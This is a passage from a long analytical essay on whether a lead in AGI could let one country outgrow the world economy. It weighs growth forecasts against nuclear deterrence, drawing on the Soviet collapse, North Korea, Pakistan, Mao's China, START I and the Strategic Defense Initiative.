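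He thinks a leader might accept that loss because rapid growth would soon make up for it. This depends heavily on how fast the economy is already growing. He expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, and an economy growing at that rate could recover from a threefold loss in about 19 months. At today's pace of one doubling every 30 years, recovery would take almost half a century. A government that cut itself off too early could suffer the loss without getting the rapid growth meant to offset it. Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible, in which the leader's output never falls but grows more slowly for a while. Threatening to cut itself off might also be enough to win the leader a trade deal that left it free to pull ahead.

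In his reply, he also assumes that the break would hurt both sides equally. The damage would depend on who controlled the parts hardest to replace, and a bloc with 55 per cent of world output but without ASML might end up with a smaller economy than its rival.

Another objection is that the winners might fear one another. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. The same worry could restrain an alliance of countries.

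Davidson gives four reasons why it might not. Members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, even though a coup makes later coups against them more likely. They might use AI to make binding promises never to split. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no faction could later use to exclude the rest. And if the bloc were a single country, its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two most convincing. The point about government is reasonable for a stable state, but the Soviet government tried to stop its republics from leaving in 1991 and failed.

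The objection that worries him most is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others through trade, copying, migration or theft. He therefore thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. The most likely way for this to happen, he thinks, is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

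### Resources in space

Davidson also argues that a country could outgrow the rest by taking resources that nobody yet owns, above all the sun's energy, even if growth does not speed up with size. Only about a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle raise output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

This might not widen the lead at all. A country with 60 per cent of world output might take only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw that they would be dominated unless they took their share. The lead would widen only if being first brought a disproportionate reward, as it would if the first country to arrive could keep the others out. Davidson leaves open whether being first would bring such a reward.

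But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reached them, the others would eventually match its technology. But if the leader had taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it had 90 per cent of world output, the others could still remain far smaller.

Capturing most of the sun's energy fits badly with the idea of winning without breaking international norms. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, and a country that took so much of the sun's energy would probably have to ignore at least the spirit of that rule. This step would also come later than the rest of the case, since a country needs a very large industrial lead before it can build on that scale.

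### Britain's rise and the new divergence

Davidson uses Britain to show that a technological lead can change countries' relative size. Its share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States now produces 1 unit for every 3 produced elsewhere. If AI raised that ratio eightfold, to 8 to 3, the American share of world output would be a little over 70 per cent. China, which starts at 1 to 4, would reach two thirds by the same calculation.

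The eightfold figure covers 1500 to 1900, when Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent. Much of the rise came before steam power had spread widely. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain had about 3 per cent of world output in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870, so its share tripled over the period that includes the Industrial Revolution. A threefold gain would take the United States to about 50 per cent, the threshold Davidson needs. It is also easier to multiply a share of 1 per cent than a share of 25 per cent.

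Britain never came close to half of world output, and Germany and the United States caught up with it within a few generations. Countries further from the new industries fared much worse. Coefficient Giving compares Britain with Mali, where income per head was about a fifth of the British level in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The gap is five times as wide as it was in 1800, even though industrial technology eventually reached Mali. The precedent is therefore better evidence that a new technology can open very large gaps between countries than that one country can keep ahead of other capable industrial powers.

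The American president's Council of Economic Advisers made the same comparison in January 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, it considered whether AI would cause a second split like the one between industrialising countries and the rest, which historians call the Great Divergence. The council found the United States ahead on most measures of AI. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, although China's public spending was an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The United States also had about 74 per cent of the computing power in a dataset of large AI clusters, though the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

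Most of the forecasts the council collected of how much AI would add to output are far below what Davidson's argument requires. Goldman Sachs expected AI to make world output 7 per cent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected a gain of 0.9 to 1.6 per cent for the United States over the same period. The highest ten-year estimate, by Aldasoro and colleagues, was 20 to 45 per cent. All of these forecasts assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The council also cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and output grows by at least 45 per cent a year, but it excludes AGI from its own analysis.

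The council also describes American policy as seeking global dominance "through technology exports". In April 2026 the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the president's annual economic report, repeated the comparison with the Great Divergence and used the phrase "global supremacy". A country trying to outgrow the rest in Davidson's sense would have to hold back many of its most profitable exports, so the stated policy could make the United States richer but make it harder for the country to outgrow others.

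### Why many economists expect no explosion

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. One reason is that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, a period that included the arrival of electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

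*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains this with weak links. Most production needs many different tasks, and the slowest holds back the rest. A laboratory with unlimited computing power still has to wait for someone to choose the hypothesis and run the experiment. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of the weak links have been automated.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this idea. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

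(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, rather than between machines and workers. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which means one task is a poor substitute for another. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and automating it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19 per cent.

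The answer depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5, automating all cognitive work would raise output by 50 per cent, and at 0.75 it would more than triple output. At 1 the gain would be infinite, because enough of one task could make up for a shortage of any other. Much of the disagreement between Davidson and the sceptics is therefore about how well an economy can work around the tasks that machines do badly, and whether any such tasks will remain.

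Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with automation speeding up research and research speeding up automation. If AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If instead machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The sceptics' model can therefore also produce the kind of explosive growth Davidson describes.

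In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes when a measure of how strongly research and automation reinforce each other exceeds 1. The measure is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 in the ordinary case, close enough to 1 that small changes in the assumptions could matter. The historical estimates are also rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic", and they describe the paper as preliminary.

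Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a very different result. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other sectors makes growth explode within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Their simulation is simple and calibrated to recent trends in AI, whereas Jones and Tonetti rely on decades of data from the wider economy. The recent trends are the better guide if AI changes other industries the way machines changed computing, but the longer record is better if AI spreads like earlier technologies.

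### How modest forecasts compare with the Soviet gap

Economists' growth forecasts remain cautious even when they are asked to assume very capable AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts who work at AI companies or on AI policy, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for American growth in the late 2040s was 2.5 per cent a year. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists forecast 3.5 per cent and the AI experts 5.3 per cent.

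Economists had given that rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. But the researchers found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive, so faster progress in AI would not settle the argument. The sample was also a small and selective part of the nearly 4,900 experts the researchers had contacted. There was a lot of uncertainty around the economists' median too, with a typical 10th to 90th percentile range of 1 to 7 per cent for the rapid scenario.

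These forecasts make it unlikely that one country will outgrow the world within a few years, but a rival could still fall behind as the Soviet Union did. If rapid progress in AI raised one country's growth from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent a year and left its rival's at 2.5 per cent, the gap would be about the same as the American lead over the Soviet Union in the decade before Gorbachev. The rival's relative size would halve in about 70 years. On the AI experts' figures, which rise from 3 to 5.3 per cent, it would halve in about 30.

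A one-off gain could also matter. If a single country automated all its cognitive work and its output rose by the 19 per cent that Jones and Tonetti's formula implies, a rival that had produced 57 per cent as much would now produce 48 per cent as much. At the Soviet rate of decline, a drop of that size would have taken about 17 years.

Total output may also be a poor guide to what a nuclear-armed rival would fear. Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to stay human for decades, including running a kindergarten and comforting a patient with dementia. These tasks hold back the growth of the whole economy because people value them, but an army needs few of them. A country might automate the production of chips, drones and missiles long before its total output began to grow rapidly. Arms factories have their own weak links, such as rare materials and skilled technicians. A rival's generals would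 still probably watch those industries more closely than the national growth rate.

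## The view that nuclear weapons still limit what a richer rival can get

Davidson leaves a rival's nuclear weapons out of his model, but James Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House collection starts from them. Fearon argues that a country could use AGI to create massive economic growth and still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed adversary. He uses "AGI" for everything from current AI to superintelligence, so he means the argument to hold however capable the systems become.

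Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani defended a similar view on 80,000 Hours in March 2026. Goldstein and Salib had reached it a year earlier, with more emphasis on what the loser of an AGI race would give up abroad. Their shared claim covers only core interests, and none of them argues that a poorer nuclear state would keep its allies or its rank.

### From a wrestling match to an auction

Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist invasion depended on its armed forces, and so on its population, economy and allies. An attacker usually had to defeat those forces before it could inflict the most harm on the civilians behind them. Fearon takes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of nuclear strategy, the point that nuclear weapons let a state inflict that harm without defeating those forces first.

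Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the result, and an intense conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. The two sides bid by running a higher risk of nuclear war or by accepting limited nuclear damage, so the side that is losing the conventional war can still raise its bid. How high each side will bid depends on how much it cares about the prize.

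Some simple arithmetic shows why this helps the weaker side. Suppose that a state in a crisis can stand firm or give way. If it stands firm, there is a chance *p* of nuclear war, and otherwise it gets what it wants. Standing firm is worth the risk as long as

p < V / (V + N)

where *V* is what the prize is worth to the state and *N* is what a nuclear war would cost it. To take invented numbers, let *N* be 100 for both sides. A government fighting for its own survival might value the prize at 100, so it will accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. A rival that would merely like to see that government gone might value the prize at 5, which gives it a limit of about 5 per cent. The rival drops out first. Its wealth does not appear in the formula, and if being richer means that it has more to lose in a nuclear war, it drops out even sooner.

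Real leaders know neither the exact risk nor each other's limits, so they can misjudge a crisis badly. Fearon does not think nuclear weapons have abolished war between great powers, and he expects the danger to be greater the more both sides care about the dispute. His examples are Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan. But a poorer state can hold out if it cares much more than its rival. Kim Jong Un, he suggests, probably cares more about keeping power in North Korea than China, South Korea or the United States care about ending his family's rule.

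A rich rival can also pay the state to give way. Suppose the state values a distant ally at 20. By the same formula, it will run a risk of up to 17 per cent to keep that ally, well above the rival's 5 per cent. But if the rival offers compensation worth 15 for giving way, the state has only 5 left to gain by standing firm, and its limit drops to about 4 per cent. A country with a very large economy can easily afford such offers.

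The Soviet withdrawal from Germany was partly a deal of this kind. In September 1990 West Germany agreed to pay 12 billion marks, and to lend another 3 billion without interest, towards the cost of keeping Soviet troops in East Germany for a few more years and then rehousing them at home. Gorbachev had other reasons to leave, but he badly needed the money. A government would find it much harder to sell its own survival, because it could not use the money after losing power. A richer rival can therefore buy outer positions more easily than core interests, even when the poorer side's deterrent works perfectly.

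### Four poor nuclear states

Winter-Levy puts America's output at 15 times Russia's, then gives a more extreme case. The United States and South Korea together produce about 1,000 times as much as North Korea, yet they have little power to make it concede on the issues it cares about most.

The Russian figure is slightly high. NationStat's *United States vs Russian Federation*, which uses World Bank data, gives 2024 output as $28.75 trillion for America and $2.17 trillion for Russia, a ratio of 13.2 to 1. Those figures use market exchange rates. Adjusting for prices makes a much bigger difference, because a dollar's worth of roubles buys more in Russia than a dollar buys in America. Statistics Times cites a price-adjusted forecast of about $7.1 trillion for Russian output in 2025, which would make the American economy only about four times as large. Russia makes most of its own weapons and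 pays its soldiers in roubles, so the lower ratio is probably a better guide to what it can afford militarily.

The North Korean figure holds up fairly well. South Korea's central bank put the North's national income at $33.79 billion, or 1.8 per cent of the South's, according to *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (The Korea Times, 2026). The ratio is 56 to 1 for South Korea alone. Adding American output for 2024 raises it to about 900 to 1, and using the 2025 figure would raise it slightly more. These numbers are rough because North Korea does not publish national accounts.

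The table compares these two states with Pakistan and Mao's China. The ratios for Russia, Pakistan and China use World Bank GDP figures at market exchange rates, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes in its FRED database as *Gross Domestic Product for Russian Federation* and equivalent series for China, Pakistan, the United States and India.

| Nuclear state | Richer rival | Rival's output as a multiple | Fell behind? | Retreated abroad? | Collapsed? | Became subject to the rival? |
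|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea since 2006 | South Korea and the United States | 56 (South Korea alone) or about 900 (both) in 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Russia since 1991 | United States | 12 in 1991, 49 in 1999, 13 in 2024 | Yes, until 1999 | Yes | No | No |
| Pakistan since 1998 | India | 7 in 1998, 10.5 in 2024 | Yes | Yes, in 1999 | No | No |
| China, 1964–76 | United States | 11 in 1964, 13 in 1969, 12 in 1976 | Slightly | No | No | No |

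None of the four states collapsed or was subjugated. The Soviet Union collapsed even though it faced a far smaller economic gap than any of them, with American output probably about twice its own. Among nuclear states, the size of the economic gap is a poor predictor of collapse.

Russia in 1999 shows most clearly where the protection stops. It was at its weakest, with an economy that had shrunk to $196 billion at market rates, less than 2.5 per cent of the American one. That March, NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic and then began bombing Serbia. Russia objected to both but could not prevent them. In the autumn it went to war to recover Chechnya, a breakaway republic inside its own borders. Western governments condemned the war, but none tried to stop it by force. When President Clinton criticised it, Boris Yeltsin replied that Clinton seemed to have forgotten that Russia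 had a full nuclear arsenal.

Pakistan offers something close to a before-and-after comparison. India's output was 6.7 times that of present-day Pakistan's territory in 1969 and about 6.8 times in 1998, when Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons. In 1971 India invaded East Pakistan in support of a Bengali independence movement, and Pakistan lost more than half its population. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and seized the heights above Kargil. India fought to drive them out, and Pakistan withdrew under American pressure, but the Indian government ordered its forces not to cross the line.

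The two wars differed in other ways. In 1971 Pakistan was already in a civil war that had sent millions of refugees into India, whereas Kargil was a dispute over a few mountain positions. India has become bolder as its economic lead has grown. Its output reached about $3.9 trillion in 2024, according to Trading Economics, against $372 billion for Pakistan. It bombed a site in Pakistan in 2019 and fired missiles at Pakistani air bases in May 2025. India still has not tried to take Pakistani territory on anything like the scale of 1971, but Pakistan's nuclear weapons have not deterred every attack on its soil.

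### How much the survivors prove

The survival of these four states is weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent conquest, because outright conquest has been rare since 1945 for states of every kind. Suppose a weak state without nuclear weapons had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding conquest in each of these periods. All four would then survive about 66 per cent of the time. Even if nuclear weapons had made survival certain, the evidence would favour that explanation over the weapons having made no difference by only about three to two.

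North Korea kept its independence without nuclear weapons for more than fifty years after the Korean War began. China had fought to save it, and Seoul lies so close to the border that North Korea could do terrible damage with conventional weapons alone. But the United States overthrew Iraq's government in 2003 and helped overthrow Libya's in 2011, after both countries had given up their nuclear programmes. North Korean officials have mentioned both cases when explaining why they will not give up theirs.

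Powerful friends may also explain some of the survivals. North Korea still needs customers and suppliers, even if Fearon is right that it no longer needs a great-power ally to deter an invasion. The Korea Times reported that its economy grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025, which South Korea's central bank attributed partly to cooperation with Russia and trade with China. North Korea makes weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine and has sent about 15,000 combat troops to support it. Such trade probably does more to explain why the state has not collapsed than why nobody has invaded it.

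Pakistan has had help from China and, for long periods, from the United States, but American help came with demands. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States told Pakistan to turn against the Taliban government in Afghanistan, which Pakistan had supported for years, and Pakistan agreed within days. Its nuclear weapons did not stop a friendly superpower, with an economy then more than 100 times the size of Pakistan's, from forcing a major change in Pakistani foreign policy.

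Mao's China is a better case for Fearon, because it had broken with Moscow by the early 1960s and had no powerful friend until it began talking to the United States in 1971. But it had very few nuclear weapons. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on the Ussuri river, and over the following months Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. China, which had been refusing to negotiate, reopened border talks that October. The Soviet Union gained no territory, but its threats seem to have changed the behaviour of another nuclear state.

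In 1969, China had no missile that could reach Moscow and probably no secure second strike. North Korea probably lacks one now, since it has perhaps 50 warheads and a few submarines that an enemy could easily track. If small, vulnerable arsenals are enough to prevent an invasion, a large, secure one should be more than enough. But cases like these are weak evidence about whether a secure arsenal prevents milder coercion, because only Russia clearly had such an arsenal.

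Some of the survivors were also closed societies. Mao's China and North Korea stopped most of their citizens from learning how people lived elsewhere, as the Soviet Union largely did before glasnost. Pakistan and the Russia of the 1990s were much more open and did not collapse either. A state therefore doesn't have to be closed to survive, but closure may matter a great deal when the richer rival is next door and speaks the same language.

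East Germany had that problem, and most of its people could watch West German television. In March 1990, after the Berlin Wall opened, they voted for parties that promised quick unification, and in October their country became part of its richer rival. East Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own, though Soviet ones had protected it for decades. It is hard to see how an arsenal would have helped a government whose voters wanted to join the other side. Unification was the nearest the Soviet bloc came to subjection, though most East Germans would not have seen it that way.

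The evidence that economic coercion fails is stronger than the evidence about survival. The United Nations severely tightened its sanctions on North Korea in 2017. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's output has only now passed its 2017 level, which suggests that the sanctions did great damage for a while. The North Korean government kept building nuclear weapons anyway. Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear states extremely mixed, and says even that is generous.

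### What the richer side could still take

Goldstein and Salib expect the country that leads in AGI to make its gains in third countries. When nuclear powers back opposite sides in a local war, they generally avoid threatening each other with nuclear weapons, so the side with the better conventional forces can expect to win. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, because Ukraine did not matter enough to Americans for a nuclear threat to be believable. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it would have the same problem deterring Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Goldstein and Salib think that, because the risk would be low, the winner might fight many more of these wars without making all-out nuclear war much more likely.

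Past wars suggest that this is too confident about who would win. As Winter-Levy points out, the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite overwhelming technological superiority. The Soviet Union also failed in Afghanistan. But much of the pressure to leave came from casualties and a public that had lost patience. A government that could send cheap autonomous machines instead of conscripts would feel far less of that pressure, so these defeats may be a poor guide to wars fought with AGI.

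Fearon is doubtful for a different reason. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and targeting can find them. He still expects that whichever country first uses AGI well on the battlefield would have a chance of seizing what he calls marginal territory, as Azerbaijan did when its drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks the most important military effect could be on arms factories. A country that used AGI to make its factories far more efficient than anyone else's would have a large advantage in any war that stayed conventional.

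Nuclear states can disagree about which territory is marginal. China treats Taiwan as part of its country, and Russia fights over Ukraine as though its security depended on it. A richer rival could also divide a large demand into small ones. Under the earlier formula, a state that values something at 20 would run a 17 per cent risk of nuclear war to keep all of it. If the rival took it in ten pieces worth 2 each, the state would run only about a 2 per cent risk to keep each one. The state can respond by treating the first small loss as a test of its resolve, which is one reason governments have risked so much over places as small as West Berlin. But a rival whose economy is growing much faster can keep making small demands.

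For the Soviet case, the most serious gap in Fearon's argument concerns attacks on a society from within. He thinks AGI's worst effects on security would come from individuals and small groups who used it to make biological or chemical weapons, or to spread distrust on a large scale. He considers it fanciful that an AGI could persuade a whole population of anything, and expects its propaganda to produce more scepticism and division instead. Division would be of limited use to a rival that wanted to rule another country, but it might be enough for one that only wanted a nuclear state to fall apart.

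Threatening retaliation is a weak defense against that kind of pressure. Karl Mueller of RAND, who writes about attacks on AI projects in the same Perry World House collection, explains that threats of punishment are unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. The victim of a covert propaganda campaign might not know whom to blame, or how much of its unrest was home-grown, as most of the Soviet Union's was. A richer rival could therefore worsen a nuclear state's internal divisions even if that state's deterrent against invasion were perfect, though no nuclear state has yet broken up because of foreign propaganda.

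### Could AI disarm the poorer side?

Everything so far assumes that the poorer state's weapons would survive an attack. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that they would not if the attacker had a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence. He thinks such a country could sabotage its rival's arsenal with millions of mouse-sized drones and build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

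Pimpale makes a more careful economic case, arguing that a disarming first strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence cannot keep up. He thinks AI could cut the leader's costs for military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

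Fearon replies that thousands of untested steps would all have to work, and that even AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 110 submarines and mobile launchers, it would destroy them all only about a third of the time. The defender could also hide bombs on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. Edward Geist of RAND expects AI to make deception easier, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase "fog of war machine".

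Some countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads, are cheap and need no advanced AI. Others are very slow to put in place. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and will finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Fearon's case is therefore strongest if the lead develops gradually. Pimpale's case depends on the rival's costs staying the same while the leader's fall, which is unlikely if the rival can copy the leader's AI within a year or two.

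Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that people can predict what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal, just as gorillas could not predict how humans might defeat them. They also warn that a government that fears a disarming strike could be quicker to fire in a crisis, even if such a strike would have failed.

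## Whether the Soviet arsenal was secure, and what it cost

A government that does not trust its own deterrent may overspend on arms or give way in disputes. If Soviet leaders distrusted theirs, their losses are weak evidence of what a secure second strike can do. Austin Long wrote in Gavin's roundtable that the Soviet deterrent was weaker than Jervis assumed, and he has developed that argument with another political scientist, Brendan Green. It depends on where the Soviet Union kept its warheads and how well the United States could find them.

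### Silos and submarines

Early missiles carried one warhead each, so an attacker used at least one missile for every missile it destroyed. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. A missile with ten warheads could in principle destroy five silos, at two warheads per silo. The Soviet Union followed in 1974, but its engineers struggled to make the warheads accurate enough to destroy silos.

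This change hurt Moscow more than Washington, as Cameron (2025) explains in *Negotiating Primacy*. By American estimates for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in fixed silos, and 20 per cent on submarines. The United States had 24 per cent on land and 50 per cent on submarines. The Soviet navy kept only about 15 per cent of its missile submarines at sea at any one time, so roughly 3 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads were at sea.

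Even the submarines at sea were not well hidden. The first modern Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to cross the ocean to threaten American cities, passing lines of American listening devices on the seabed. In 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* followed one for about six weeks. Moscow learned how exposed its submarines were partly from John Walker, an American naval officer who sold it secrets from the late 1960s until 1985. Newer submarines with longer-range missiles could later stay close to home, protected by Soviet ships and aircraft, but the US Navy planned to hunt them there too.

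Long and Green conclude that the United States became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts had realised. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, takes this to mean that a lack of intelligence no longer rules out a disarming first strike. That goes rather far, because following one submarine for weeks is very different from destroying every submarine at the same time. The evidence on mobile missiles is also mixed. Cameron quotes American officials of the later 1980s who privately admitted that they had "no ability to effectively target" the Soviet ones.

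### How many missiles would have survived

By 1979 Soviet engineers had strengthened their silos enough for about 300 land-based missiles to survive an American first strike. American analysts thought as many as 650 might survive, so they considered the Soviet Union more secure than the Soviets themselves did.

A simple formula shows why the lower number worried Soviet planners. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of *N* silos, and each warhead has an independent chance *p* of destroying its target, the number of silos left is

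N × (1 − p)²

The Soviet Union had about 1,400 silos. About 300 would survive if *p* were 54 per cent, but only 56 if it were 80 per cent. The United States was developing more accurate missiles that would raise *p*.

But 56 missiles with four warheads each would still carry 224 warheads, which by Glaser's estimate is probably enough to ruin a large country. The calculation assumes that the surviving crews receive an order to fire and that nothing stops the missiles on the way. Soviet planners worried that either assumption could fail.

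Soviet leaders' worries about their arsenal dated back at least to the late 1960s, when Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran a leading missile research institute, told Brezhnev that only a guaranteed ability to retaliate would deter an attack. A decade later, according to Cameron, they feared that the United States was building forces that could win a nuclear war or make Moscow back down in a crisis.

In a 2017 paper, Green and Long examined these reactions and asked why both superpowers competed so hard if mutual vulnerability made nuclear competition pointless. According to a summary in Public Diplomacy Press and Blog Review (2017), they concluded that mutual assured destruction does not exist, because both governments behaved as though a nuclear war might happen. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Green adds that the United States sought weapons able to destroy large parts of the Soviet arsenal.

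A state can prepare to fight a nuclear war while expecting the war to ruin it. In 1968 a Soviet defence ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. In the CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s* (1988), American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders thought either side could devastate the other after absorbing an attack, but found that Soviet forces were still training for months of nuclear combat. Officers have to plan for the failure of deterrence, so their plans are weak evidence that they expected to be disarmed.

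Gorbachev's own words are better evidence of what Soviet leaders believed than the inferences of the American agencies, which had misjudged the silos. In a heated Politburo debate in May 1987, he argued that parity gave the country "a reliable guarantee" of its defence because any attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. He added that if the leadership started counting rifle against rifle, it could forget about building socialism. He had reason to sound confident because he was arguing for arms cuts, but he also acted on this view by making large concessions on nuclear weapons.

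Soviet doubts about the deterrent were real, but they do little to explain the retreat. The leaders who worried most about the arsenal, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, kept up military spending and invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet Union lost Eastern Europe under Gorbachev, who thought the deterrent was good enough.

### Trucks, trains and the Dead Hand

The deterrent also became more secure while Gorbachev retreated. From 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the Topol, a single-warhead missile carried on a large truck, and later put ten-warhead missiles on trains. The American agencies expected mobile systems, including submarines and bombers, to make up well over half of Soviet intercontinental forces by the late 1990s. New submarines were quieter and could operate under the Arctic ice.

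Perimeter, the system for retaliating after the leadership had been killed, went into service in 1985. The version the Soviet Union adopted was only partly automatic. A few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets if the leadership had activated the system in a crisis and sensors then detected nuclear explosions and links to the leaders went dead. As they flew across the country, these rockets would broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Perimeter shows that Soviet planners took the threat of an attack on their command system seriously, but it also made such an attack much less likely to succeed.

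Soviet forces could also fire on warning, before American warheads landed. This might deter an attacker just as well, but it is not a second strike in the strict sense, and it leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false.

### A treaty that favoured the richer side

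Cameron argues that the United States used arms control to tilt the nuclear balance in its favour. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) cut the Soviet Union's heaviest land-based missiles from 308 to 154. It put much looser limits on cruise missiles and accurate submarine-launched missiles, in which the United States led. During the talks, Admiral William Crowe, America's top military officer, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

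Moscow kept its mobile missiles, with a limit of 1,100 warheads. In peacetime they had to stay in areas of 5 square kilometres, with no more than ten missiles in each, which made them easier to find. But they could disperse over up to 125,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of England. If one warhead could wreck any launcher within 5 kilometres, an attacker who did not know where the launchers were would need about 1,600 warheads to cover one such area. Moscow had to notify Washington before dispersing them, which could be awkward in a crisis.

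The treaty probably made little difference to the Soviet ability to retaliate. An internal Soviet analysis expected the United States to end up with at least 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union with 7,380. This gap would matter if the two sides were competing to destroy each other's missiles, but it would not change whether either country survived the war. Some Soviet foreign ministry officials welcomed the cuts because they wanted to rely less on vulnerable silos.

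Economic weakness seems to have affected the terms Gorbachev accepted. He complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" compared with his own. In the summer of 1991 he hurried to settle the last points before a meeting of the G7, the group of the largest Western economies, from which he hoped to get financial help. A richer rival can therefore improve its nuclear position through negotiation, without outspending the other side on weapons. The advantage the United States gained this way was too small to threaten the Soviet deterrent.

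### What Star Wars did

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983. Critics doubted that it could stop a full Soviet attack, but Soviet leaders worried more about what it might do after an American first strike, and Andropov quickly accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first. Suppose that a shield stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads. If the Soviet Union fired all 1,400 of its silo missiles, each carrying four warheads, 560 warheads would get through. If only 56 missiles survived a first strike, about 22 warheads would get through. An imperfect shield is therefore much more dangerous when combined with accurate missiles than it is alone.

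Some people credit SDI with forcing the Soviet Union into a contest it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, makes the milder claim in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that SDI played some part in the end of the Soviet Union. The best evidence on what Moscow did comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the party secretary for the defence industry. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to reconstruct the Soviet response.

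At first the Soviet defence industry tried to copy the American programme. In July 1985 the government approved two large packages of research. D-20 covered missile defences on the ground, and SK-1000 covered weapons in space and nearly all Soviet satellites and space launchers. Most of the projects already existed, and many never got beyond paper. Work on a laser weapon called Skif, for example, had begun in 1976. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a mock-up of Skif, which failed to reach orbit because of a software error. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped.

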